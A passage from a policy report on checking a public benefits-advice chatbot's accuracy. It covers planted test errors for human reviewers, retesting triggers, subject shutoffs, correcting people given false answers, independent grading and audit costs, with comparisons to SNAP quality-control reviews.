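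The effect may not be the same size here, because checking a paragraph against benefit rules is quite different from looking for shapes in a picture. But a lawyer who finds one faulty conversation in a hundred has the same reason to start skimming, and planting errors in the logs takes little work. Staff can copy real answers and change the earnings limit from £800 to £900, or delete the sentence about the 14-day deadline. If one in every hundred real answers is wrong, adding ten of these altered copies per hundred gives reviewers an error to find in about one answer in ten, and 10% more to read.

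The operator can also use planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. If they catch 40 out of 50, their sensitivity is about 80%, and the operator can correct the reviewers' score with the same formula it uses for the judge. The planted errors have to resemble the chatbot's real ones, including omissions, or the result will overstate the reviewers' sensitivity. Staff should know that the logs contain planted errors, and the operator must remove those answers before calculating the chatbot's accuracy.

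### Acting on what the checks find

These checks are of little use unless a specific person has to respond to the results. That person needs enough authority to delay a new version and should not depend on the launch team for a promotion. ACUS recommends that the people who review an agency's decisions be able to work without pressure or fear for their jobs, which Virginia's reviewers could not do. However, state officials complain in the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* that USDA's limits on how closely their reviewers may work with program staff slow their response to problems. A reasonable compromise is to keep the grading separate but send every confirmed error straight to the people who write the web pages and instructions.

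The owner also needs a list of events that trigger a new test. The reference answers, the questions with expert-confirmed answers, are the natural tool for this. GDS already measures the effect of every change it makes to GOV.UK Chat, but some changes come from outside the operator's team:

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| A law or benefit rate changes | Correct the reference answers first, then ask everything on that subject before and after the change takes effect |
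| A department edits an official page | Questions whose answers depend on that page |
| The developer updates or retires a model | Every reference question, and the automated judge |
| Staff change the instructions or filters | Every reference question, including some that the chatbot should decline |
| Someone confirms an error in public use | That question in several wordings, and related questions |

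The operator should ask the chatbot each test question more than once. If the chatbot gets a question wrong one time in five, asking once has an 80% chance of missing the fault. Asking ten times reduces that to 11%.

When a fix will take longer than the public can safely wait, the owner should be able to switch off the subject within minutes. Anyone who asks about carers' earnings, for example, would then get the official page and a phone number. The operator should decide in advance what justifies this, such as a false statement about a deadline or income limit that the chatbot makes again when staff repeat the question. It should announce each closure and include the questions left unanswered when it calculates its answer rate. Otherwise, it could use the switch to hide a bad score, or close a subject for political reasons that nobody outside can examine.

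The operator should tell people who have already received a false answer. When a state finds an error in a household's SNAP benefit, it corrects that benefit. A chatbot's operator can likewise begin with the people whose conversations are in its sample, but it should also look for others who received the same false answer. If staff read 1% of the answers and find a particular error once, perhaps 100 people have received it, although the number could be anywhere from a handful to more than 500. Staff can find many of them by searching the logs for similar questions.

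Where users sign in, the operator can put a correction next to the original answer. For an anonymous chatbot, it could let people leave an email address for corrections, and publish a dated list of false answers for everyone else. A useful notice to Dana would state that the earnings limit is £800 across all her work, what to do if she has exceeded it, and whether the agency will take the chatbot's mistake into account before it reclaims any money. The agency's phone staff and debt collectors should get the same list, so that she does not have to convince them that the chatbot gave the false answer.

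Published results should include enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculation: the number of answers drawn and graded, how staff chose them, the marking rules, the accuracy score with its margin, the answer rate, and separate figures for high-stakes subjects. In SNAP, a state that completes less than 98% of its required reviews must submit a corrective plan. A chatbot's operator could likewise account for every question drawn, including those that got no reply, and so avoid a dispute like New York's.

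Someone outside the operator should draw a smaller random sample from the full log and grade it without seeing the first grades. If the operator supplied the sample, it could leave out bad answers. If the outside graders looked only at answers marked wrong, they would repeat the fault in the states' second looks. Under SNAP, a state can take a disputed case to an arbitrator who had no part in the re-review and has 20 days to decide. An operator and its outside graders could use a similar procedure when they disagree about what the law requires.

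### What it costs

A charity or a small council may say that it can't afford all this and would do more good by improving its web pages. Expert time is expensive. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that SNAP's reviews cost about $100 million a year, or about $2,200 per case.

Reading an answer is much quicker than investigating a household. If an expert needs 20 minutes to check an answer properly, 865 answers take about 290 hours, less than a fifth of one person's working year. Checking 865 answers on each of ten high-stakes subjects would take about 2,900 hours, or just under two people working full-time for a year. That is a small fraction of the time the Canada Revenue Agency spends reviewing phone calls. The sample hardly grows with traffic, so these checks cost a national agency little more than they cost a city, and a large operator has a weak case for skipping them because of the cost.

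Software can make finding errors cheaper. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated checks on food benefits before the state pays them. Under the main assumptions, choosing cases by statistical risk alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with an AI tool that pointed reviewers to particular discrepancies. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the tool would catch 80% of the errors visible in the documents, which no state has yet shown in practice. He also assumed that it could not catch income from a job the applicant never mentioned, so the tool would have missed Dana's cleaning money too.

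The objection is stronger for a small charity. It could limit the chatbot to the few subjects its staff know well and grade 300 answers a year, which takes about 100 hours and gives a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Several charities that advise on the same benefits could share one set of reference answers and grade each other's samples, which would also provide the outside check. An operator that can't manage that can still put its pages online with a good search box and leave the questions to people with time to answer them.
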